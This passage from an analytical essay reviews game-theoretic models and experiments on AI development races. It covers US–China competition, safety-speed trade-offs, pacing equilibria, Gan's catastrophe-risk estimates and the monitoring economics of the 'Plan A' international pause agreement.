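The highest score always wins in that model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the weaker side a chance and applies the model to two states building a dangerous military technology. It calls a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory very likely. A state that leads by 0.4, after subtracting the performance it gave up for safety, wins 60 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 98 percent of the time when it is 10. Cutting corners improves a state's chances much more in the second case, so decisive races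 are usually more dangerous.

Decisiveness also determines whether it is good for rivals to know each other's capabilities. If they learn that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, they drop their precautions. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. They expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end.

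The American and Chinese governments can test each other's released models, and by most estimates the two countries are months apart. Open comparison of their models probably eases the pressure to race if either side can make up a loss later, as Prasad and Welch think. But if a lead of a few months could decide the race, as Aschenbrenner fears, each new benchmark result showing that China has almost caught up gives both sides a reason to be less careful.

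Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology, and not just the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then takes less care, because its own precautions protect it less. This version probably describes AI better, since an AI from a second-place laboratory could also escape control. In another version, states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A democracy that minds a lot is still less careful when racing a reckless autocracy than when racing another democracy. The assumption that democracies mind more comes from research on military casualties and may not hold for AI.

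A longer lead may not always reduce the danger, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a lagging state with a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a 2021 model by Stafford and others, a wider gap raises the risk if enmity is high and lowers it only if enmity is low. Supporters of racing want a long lead because they regard the rivalry as bitter, but a long lead may increase the risk in a bitter rivalry.

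### When a safety rule helps and when it only costs

Rules matter more directly in the race game in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers need a certain number of steps to reach a large prize, and at each step they play either SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE costs money and is slower. Playing UNSAFE is faster, but the developer may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and this becomes more likely the more often it has ignored safety. It may also get caught and earn nothing for that step.

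Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players, who tend to imitate whoever is doing better rather than calculate an equilibrium, to see which behaviour spreads. Some players always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and some start with SAFE and then copy their rival's last move.

When the prize is large and near, what the players earn along the way hardly matters. Suppose UNSAFE players move 1.5 times as fast. Two players who make the same choice share the prize, but two UNSAFE players get it 1.5 times as quickly and each may lose its share in a disaster. Both are better off playing SAFE if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. But an UNSAFE player who meets a SAFE one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads only if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent.

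Regulation therefore helps when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent, because players drift towards UNSAFE although they would all do better if everyone were SAFE. Above 78 percent, they choose SAFE without a rule. Below 33 percent, a rule prevents risks worth taking. The range where a rule helps grows as more developers join, because a single reckless player can win the race.

When the prize is distant, players depend on their earnings from each step and mostly play SAFE, sometimes even when the danger is so small that they would earn more by hurrying. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk in those cases. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found that unsafe behaviour became much less common, and there was less need for regulation, when a few players had many more competitors than the rest.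 Other researchers have since had language models play a version of the game, as in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

These results apply better to ordinary product failures than to a loss of control over AI. In the main version of the game, the reckless developer bears the loss from its own disaster. Han and colleagues got similar results when all the developers shared the loss and the prize could be won soon, but that version still leaves out harm to people outside the race. They would leave developers alone at a 10 percent chance of disaster. That may be sensible if a disaster destroys one company's profits, but not if it could kill everyone.

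### Whether danger restrains the rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than a bitter enemy's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and racing carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Four outcomes are possible, depending on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be and how far apart they are:

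- Both pause, because the catastrophe would cost more than winning could bring.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears being the only one to pause.
- The leader pauses and the follower races, because the follower sees a chance to overtake and worries less about catastrophe.

Supporters of racing fear the fourth outcome. In this model, that outcome depends on what the follower believes about the danger, so an American government could also try to prevent it by persuading Beijing that the danger is real. This is consistent with Leicht and Singer's suggestion that China might change its position if its own companies saw warning signs.

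*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which everyone shares the risk of catastrophe and the winner takes nearly all the gains. In this model, the size of the catastrophe does not affect each player's decision, and players rush to deploy AI even when they expect to lose by it. A greater danger widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss.

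### Racing, pacing and a moving safety threshold

Amodei's September essay prompted two economists to ask whether firms that care only about profit could slow down without a government forcing them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Their model has four parts:

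- **Capability.** A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead.
- **Safety threshold.** This is the capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a steady speed, somewhere between 0 and 1, that the firms cannot change.
- **Hazard.** There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is positive and never falls as the distance grows, though each further step adds no more danger than the one before. A pause does not end the danger at once, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.
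- **Profit.** A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The first effect is stronger, so both firms gain when both advance equally. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

Racing means going at full speed forever. Pacing means that the firms, once level, advance exactly as fast as the threshold, which carries no risk. To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, rising hazard.

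Call the speed of safety g, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit α, and the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it β. Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − g of capability per unit of time. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. These two amounts divide the possible outcomes into three regions:

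| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two amounts | Racing and pacing are both possible | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

In the first region, the firms gain more from extra growth than they lose from the danger, so they race even if they could agree not to. In the third region, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The numbers are rates in the model's own units of time, so an effective hazard of 0.5 does not mean a 50 percent chance of disaster in a year.

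The middle region is the most interesting for policy because the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead. If the leader expects the follower to pace once it has caught up, the leader slows down. If the leader expects the follower to race regardless, slowing down until the follower catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, and racing at once is worth 0.3448. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to start a race that leaves both firms worse off.

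Faster safety research favours pacing, since there is less to gain by outrunning it. If safety in the example moved at 0.9 of full speed, the boundaries would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. A greater hazard and more patient firms also favour pacing. The finding about hazard contradicts *Strategic Preemption*, in which more danger never helps. One reason for the difference is that only the frontier creates hazard here, so a leader reduces the danger as soon as it slows down. That assumption is fair if the most capable model is by far the most dangerous, but not if any of several models could cause the catastrophe.

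Two features of the pacing equilibrium would trouble a government. First, the follower races until it draws level, and a leader that chooses to pace lets it catch up, though the leader sometimes does best to race a little further before pacing. Companies might accept a tie, but a government that fears Chinese dominance would be giving up the lead it wants to protect. Second, if the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader races forever, because waiting for safety would sacrifice too much growth and still leave it exposed to the danger. Firms that want to pace therefore have to start before the frontier gets that far.

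Fudenberg and Koh treat the players as firms. In a footnote they say only that they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### Hidden capabilities

Pacing holds in the middle region because each firm expects that if it cheats, its rival will start racing. That threat can deter cheating only if the rival notices it. But AI companies often have unreleased internal models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability.

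Suppose the lag is six months and firms that pace themselves move at half of full speed. A firm that secretly races gains three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too but cannot close the gap, because both firms have the same top speed. The cheater keeps its extra profits until a disaster happens. In the middle region, pacing can therefore last only if the lag is short enough. Outside that region the length of the lag doesn't matter, because pacing fails if the effective hazard is low and holds if the hazard is high enough.

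Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, follow the companies' internal progress, and Amodei has proposed similar access. Such access might help American companies trust each other, but it would not increase trust between the American and Chinese governments unless they exchanged the results and Chinese laboratories also admitted evaluators.

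The result also points to a drawback of holding models back. When a government delays releases, a rival finds it harder to see how far that government's laboratories have got. A Chinese official who knows that the best American models are under review may assume the worst about what they can do. Telling Beijing roughly what the unreleased models can do would reduce this problem, but it would also show that the approach behind them works. Competitors learned from OpenAI's o1 in this way.

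By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues consider the same kind of knowledge dangerous, because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Knowing that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to choose a lower one. When rivals can keep adjusting, each can also use that knowledge to make its restraint conditional on the other's. This looks more like the contest between the United States and China, which has already lasted through many generations of models.

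### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much faster competing laboratories go than they would under a common rule. In its model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research accumulates over time and makes each later stage less dangerous, so going slower usually reduces the total risk.

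| Situation | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Months to the end of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not help them win | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| One laboratory slows to 0.06%, the others choose freely | 35% at the other two | About 20 for the other two | 57% |

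The 75 percent and the 18 months are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not an estimate of the real danger or a prediction of how long a race would last. Gan also sets the strength of the competition so that the laboratories choose to spend 50 percent. The model's result is that, given these assumptions, a pace of 69 months would maximise the laboratories' combined profits.

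That pace is close to a halt in capability research. The research still makes progress only because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which multiplies it almost 2,900 times over 69 months, so that even 0.06 percent of it is a lot of computing. The calculation also leaves out what customers would gain from getting better AI sooner. The version with a 12-month limit is closer to what a government might adopt, and it leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

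### Why the laboratories hurry

Gan separates two reasons why laboratories go too fast. First, a laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win the commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Second, each of the three laboratories produces a third of the danger but ignores the losses of the other two, which a catastrophe would also destroy.

How much each reason matters depends on which one is removed first, because the reasons multiply each other. A laboratory that counts a third of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed. If speed no longer helps a laboratory win, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule achieves. If the laboratories instead start by counting all the danger they create, the chance falls to 33 percent, and ending the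 contest accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent.

The split also depends on the assumed danger. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the laboratories spend more than half their computing power on research however weak the competition is, because of the shared hazard and ordinary impatience. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but he argues that his model should use a higher number because it represents the risk in a race already under way at full speed.

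One laboratory's restraint achieves little because the other two still produce most of the danger. If one slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is 27 percent of the reduction that a rule binding all three would bring. This supports Anthropic's reasoning for declining to pause alone, but not the conclusion that a federal rule would be pointless. Gan covers American laboratories here and leaves restraint between countries to a separate paper.

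Open publication would remove both reasons for hurrying. If every laboratory immediately shared everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and each would have to take account of all the danger its work added. The laboratories would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. The spread of knowledge, which supporters of racing usually treat as a threat to the lead, also makes racing less rewarding. Real publication is slower and less complete, and Gan points out that publishing would also help foreign rivals.

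### Gan's verdict on the White House Accord

In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much as before by hurrying. The audits might make companies do more safety work, but companies would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, which would offset part of the benefit. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent if the laboratories also followed a common rule on speed.

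Gan also says that a voluntary promise to go slower would not hold. This follows from his model, in which each laboratory picks one research share for the whole race and cannot respond to what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and a promise may hold if each can see whether the other is keeping it. The Accord's audits could provide that information if the companies shared the results, though the Accord does not require them to publish them. Gan is right that the Accord does not address speed, but he gives too little weight to the possibility that its audits could later help such a promise hold.

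### What the models assume

The players in these models mostly know things that no government knows. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know exactly how far they are above the safety threshold and how quickly the threshold is rising. But Amodei and Lifland differ by years on how long safety work needs, and nobody can convert either view into an effective hazard precisely enough to tell which of the three regions the United States and China are in. The models can show that a conclusion follows from certain conditions, but they can't show that those conditions hold.

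Treating a country as a single player with a single goal is another large simplification. The White House, Anthropic and OpenAI want different things, and a president may be less patient than a company. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, that impatience would favour racing. On the other hand, the firms in their model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. A government that also counted the lives lost would have more reason to pace itself.

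The models also give the leader few ways to protect its position. Except in the case of open publication, the follower learns nothing from the leader's work, so the models leave out distillation and theft. Neither side can restrict the other's chips or sabotage its data centres. Most importantly for the racing argument, no player can build a longer lead now and use it for safety later. Armstrong and colleagues fix each team's capability at the start, and Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same top speed, so a leader can never pull further ahead of a follower that is also racing.

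## Models of a cautious leader with a rival behind it

Chinese laboratories learn from American ones, so the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) builds this dependence into a model of two countries and asks how long a government can hold back its own industry while a foreign rival keeps going. The model covers the same stretch of AI progress as his study of three competing laboratories. A leader at full speed again completes it in 18 months, and the follower starts six months behind.

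### How long a leader can stop

The follower's progress each month has two parts:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which is learning from the leader. Its own research speeds up as it gets more computing power and better models to help with the work. Through diffusion, it closes a fixed fraction of the gap, δ, each month, and it gains nothing this way once it has caught up. In Gan's main example, δ is 10.6 percent, and diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

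If the leader stops, the follower slows down as the gap narrows, because it has less left to copy. A simpler version of the model, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the gap is 100 points when the leader stops, and each month the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research and closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap by copying.

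| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion | Total monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |

At its initial speed of 16.7 points a month, the follower would close the gap in six months. It takes 12 because it slows as the gap narrows. The catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. Here u is about 3.9, and ln(4.9)/0.133 is about 12.

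A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down in this way. If it had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. It would take less than six months because computing power keeps growing, so the follower would have more of it than the leader had at the same stage. A leader can therefore pause for longer when its rival keeps up mainly by copying, provided that copying doesn't make the rival faster than the leader.

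The 12 months is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. He then worked out how much diffusion would make both estimates true. Nobody has directly measured diffusion's share of the follower's progress, but in the simpler version it would have to be 94 percent if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight.

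### How slowly a leader can go

A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the 100-point example, the leader's normal speed is 16.7 points a month. If it slows to 5 points a month, the gap shrinks to about 12 points and stays there. If it slows to 2 points a month, the follower overtakes it after about 18 months.

But a leader can stay ahead and still lose most of its margin. With a gap of 12 points, it could stop for only about three months before the follower caught up, compared with 12 months at the start. A long slowdown therefore leaves a country much less time to stop later, when stopping might matter more.

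In the full model, a leader normally spends half its computing power on making AI more capable, but it could cut that share to about 0.86 percent of its total computing power and never lose the lead. The follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed, and because speed rises with the square root of computing power, the leader can match it with less than 2 percent of the computing power it normally uses for this research. If the leader cut the share to 0.5 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. At 0.06 percent, the share that would maximise the combined profits of Gan's three competing laboratories, this would take under 14 months. A rule designed without a foreign rival in mind can therefore be too strict, but a cautious government can still choose from most of the range between 50 percent and zero.

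### When a domestic rule raises the danger everywhere

Either country's AI can cause a catastrophe in this model, and the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Gan again assumes that a leader racing alone has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. He also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for instance by using its AI to stop the other's. The table gives his results when the follower races throughout. Because of rounding, the two sources of danger don't always add up to the total.

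| What the leader does | Global chance of catastrophe | Caused by the leader's AI | Caused by the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Slows whenever its monthly risk would pass a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Uses only older models in its research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Races, but spends 25% of computing power on safety | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Spends 5% on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
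| Pauses for 12 months and sells the computing power to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |

If there were no follower, the risk ceiling would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68 percent. With a follower racing, both rules make the world less safe than a full-speed race, because they slow the leader down in the second half of the capability scale, where three quarters of the danger lies. A full-speed leader crosses that half in its last three months. Slowing down there lets the follower catch up with less safety knowledge, and its AI then accounts for a much larger share of the danger.

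Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay over the whole period, including the early months when neither country's models are very dangerous. The version with 5 percent for capability, 25 percent for safety and 70 percent for customers cuts the global risk by about half.

The AI Futures Project, which proposed all of these rules, prefers to slow down late. It argues that the danger is greatest then and that smarter models can do more of the work on alignment. Gan assumes that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge however capable the models are, so his numbers don't reflect this second reason. If better models make safety research much faster, a late delay is worth more than his table suggests. The AI Futures Project also grants that early delay may be better if rivals can easily steal or distil models, and it would relax its risk ceiling if China sped up. So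 the two sides disagree less about late delay than about keeping a rigid risk ceiling while a rival catches up.

The result also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent with a race, 99 percent with the risk ceiling and 97 percent with the rule about older models, so these two rules are no longer worse than racing. The 12-month pause with safety research still leaves a 94 percent chance, because nothing the leader does at home makes the follower's AI safe. That would fall to 47 percent if the follower also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, which supports Rendall and colleagues' case for giving safety methods to a rival.

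How a country uses a delay matters as much as how long the delay lasts. A year's pause with no safety research leaves the risk at 71 percent, higher than in a full-speed race in which the leader devotes a quarter of its computing power to safety. Devoting that computing power to safety takes nothing from capability research and so doesn't shorten the lead, which means that even a government convinced it must race has little reason to refuse.

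### Moving faster, sharing less or stopping together

Supporters of racing want the leader to move fast now so that it has time for caution later. In Gan's full-speed race, the leader stays ahead, but the time it could pause before being caught falls from 12 months to a low of 9.9. Gan doesn't test a leader that speeds up beyond its normal pace, but his equation can be applied to the 100-point example. If the leader doubled its speed for a year, the gap would grow to 200 points, but the catch-up time would rise only from 12 months to about 16, because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy.

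Suppose AI becomes dangerous at the level this leader would reach in two years at normal speed. At that speed, the leader arrives in month 24 and can wait there until month 36, when the follower catches up. At double speed, it arrives in month 12 and can wait until about month 28. Racing therefore gives the leader four more months at the dangerous level, but the wait ends eight months sooner. This could be a good trade if safety research is useful only on the most advanced models, but it is a bad one if research on less advanced models also helps or if governments need the time to prepare.

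A government can also lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower. In Gan's model, halving diffusion, for example through better security at the laboratories, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra months for a longer pause, the global risk falls from 29 to 18 percent. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as restrictions on chips might do, raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months and lowers the risk to 24 percent. In the simpler version of the model, equal cuts of 10 percent to diffusion or to the follower's research speed each add about 0.6 months. Gan doesn't model the cost or feasibility of such measures.

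He also assumes here that the follower doesn't adapt. If it replaced copying with its own research and kept the same speed, it would catch up sooner, in 7.6 months instead of 12 if diffusion made up 41 percent of its progress. Better security is worthwhile if China can't make up for what it loses, but a policy that pushed China into building an equally fast research programme of its own would shorten the pause America could safely take.

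A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29 percent if the leader pauses alone. But two countries can keep pausing after month 12, when a leader on its own would have to restart or lose its lead. If both keep their promise and the first to finish makes the other safe, the chance falls to 7 percent after a 24-month joint pause and to 2.3 percent after 36 months. If the first to finish does not make the other safe, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 percent chance.

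### Plan A

The AI Futures Project described such an agreement in detail in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it released in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and temporarily stop training new models. They then let AI advance under shared rules to the level of top human experts, pause there in 2035 and restart in 2040.

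Neither country has to trust the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text, explains the checks:

- The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make.
- They trace existing chips through sales records and look for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of all chips.
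- They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can see what the other is doing.
- Both raise the limit on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount.

The planners expect that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. They think China would accept the deal because it shares some of the same fears and, being behind, would be well served by an enforced tie. The plan is deliberately less realistic about America, and Astral Codex Ten calls it a wish list in which America makes only good decisions while other countries behave as they normally would.

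The plan also requires companies to publish their research methods, though not the trained models themselves. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* explains that each country could then object to anything dangerous in the other's research, and perhaps the two could agree to ban it. Openness would also reduce the benefit of hurrying, but it would help cheats too. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates that 38 percent of all progress would leak to secret projects in a usable form, compared with 7 percent if inspectors worked in isolation and revealed almost nothing.

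### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Gan asks what would stop either country from cheating during a pause like this. In his model, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 in an open race. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors expose the cheating in time, the rival restarts its own programme and each country gets 1.0, as in an open race.

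A 32 percent chance of exposure is enough to remove the gain from cheating, because cheating is then worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the promise. But inspectors have to find the cheating within the response window, the time a country has to act before a secret advance makes it lose its position. For a follower that cheats, Gan sets this window equal to the time the follower needs to catch up with the leader's paused models. That is 12 months at the beginning, if the leader can restart at once.

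The window for detecting cheating shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep installing computers. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating in month 18 would therefore have eight times as much as at the beginning, while the models it had to catch up with would be the same. Inspectors would have less time to find the cheating and would need to monitor more intensively to keep the chance of exposure at 32 percent. More intensive monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

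| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | What remains of the gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months. The clock in Gan's title refers to this time limit. After it, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, even though the gap between their models hasn't changed.

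Cheaper monitoring prolongs cooperation the most. At half the cost, the countries can afford to protect a window as short as 3.45 months, and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart before a cheating rival could catch up. At double the cost, the agreement never starts. A delay in restarting also shortens cooperation, which would end in month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its programme.

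The countries could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this lowers the chance of catastrophe by about a third. He applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk he assumes under cooperation in the game, which raises the value of keeping the agreement from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, the countries will pay more for monitoring, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

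Goldstein and Salib argue that rivals have the most reason to cancel a race when they are level. In Gan's model, that is also when an agreement is hardest to keep. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. The two therefore can't start cooperating at the original monitoring cost, though they can at half that cost. If they are also equal in capability, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day, so the agreement works only if a short lead isn't enough to win. Cooperation never starts if a lead of six months of full-speed progress would be decisive, but it lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of such progress. A narrowing American lead may therefore strengthen the case for a deal and make good monitoring more urgent.

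### How firm the dates are

The window shrinks because computing power grows, and this result holds under most changes to the model. The dates are less reliable because they depend on values that Gan chose without evidence. He values control over the future at 4 and everything else about survival at 1. He also assumes that each country expects half of that control if they race. A country with a head start would probably expect more, which leaves the follower with less to gain from a race but even less to gain from cooperating. If the leader expected 60 percent, the follower would be ready to cheat after month 2.9.

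The game also assumes lower risks than the rest of the model, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race instead of the simulation's 80 percent. When Gan uses the simulation's risks, a race is so likely to kill everyone that the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught. By month 6.1, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the leader's threat to race believable, but monitoring becomes too expensive after month 10.4. If he instead lowers the assumed risk of full-speed development to 25 percent, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

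A 32 percent chance of catching a cheat is enough to deter a rival that makes decisions as the model assumes, but a rival that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so many governments would also want better odds. Raising the chance of detection to 90 percent within the first 12-month window would require monitoring that costs about 5.2 in the model's units. That is more than three times what either country gains, so on these numbers a cautious government would not sign.

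Other assumptions may make the agreement look more fragile than it is. Gan treats cheating as successful once the follower passes the leader's paused models. In his simulation, however, a leader that waits out the full 36 months after the follower starts cheating still finishes first, in month 39.6. Once the follower overtakes the leader, it can no longer draw on the leader's ideas, and it is much slower on its own. In that case, the follower benefits from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it could use the lead for an attack.

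Plan A also differs from the pause in Gan's model in that it stops AI much later, at the level of top human experts rather than when AI can automate machine learning engineering. Because companies publish their methods under Plan A and both countries work under the same capability limit, the two would probably be closer to equal than in Gan's main example, and this shortens the window. On the other hand, the cheat in Gan's model can use computing power that keeps doubling, whereas under Plan A inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If that works, a secret project has only the computing power it hid at the start, and the window no longer runs out.

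Inspectors can't prevent an open breakdown, in which a government throws them out and uses every chip it has. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* cites an estimate of about a 50 percent chance that the deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, and puts the risk from a secret project at around 20 percent. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the computers built during the pause to fuel stacked inside a city with a fire at the gates. The computers might help people make AI safe, but if the deal failed, they would make an intelligence explosion much faster. *Strategic Preemption* finds a similar trade-off in its model, where verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

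The planners propose building the new American data centres in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada, where neither country could easily defend them against its rival. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own machines to stop the other from seizing them, and both would return to a smaller stock of chips agreed in advance. That would undo most of the growth that shortens the response window. But each government would have to put some of its most valuable equipment within its rival's reach, which is a lot to ask of two countries that can't yet agree to slow down. A less demanding way to get part of the same protection is to install fewer new chips during the pause. In Gan's model, slower growth in computing power makes the agreement last longer, though it also leaves the laboratories with less computing power for safety research.

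## Experiments with people and language models

The formal models rely on assumptions about how rivals behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people race each other for money and recorded their choices. The experiment is a two-player version of the theoretical race game with SAFE and UNSAFE moves, which Han had earlier helped to develop.

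### A race for two pounds

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Their average age was 28, and 44 percent were South African. The software matched each person with an anonymous rival, and the researchers asked both to imagine that they ran companies competing for "technological supremacy".

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player one step along the track, and Unsafe moves a player 1.5 steps. After the fifth round and each later one, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who are level get 50 each. They also earn a few points in each round:

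| Player's choice | Points if the rival plays Safe | Points if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Playing Unsafe earns 1.4 points more than playing Safe and moves the player half a step further, whatever the rival does. The risk comes only at the end, when the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players who tie face the same risk, and a loser faces none.

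Suppose the maximum is 60 percent, both players have played Safe for eight rounds, and the ninth turns out to be the last. If both play Safe again, they tie with 59 points each. If only one plays Unsafe, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, for a total of 110.4 points. One Unsafe choice in nine rounds brings a 6.7 percent chance of losing everything, so that player can expect 103 points, while the rival gets 8.6. If both play Unsafe, they tie with 60 points each, but the same 6.7 percent risk lowers the expected result to 56. Each player therefore does better by playing Unsafe, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both played Safe. Two players who choose Unsafe in all nine rounds can expect only 27 points each.

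### What people did

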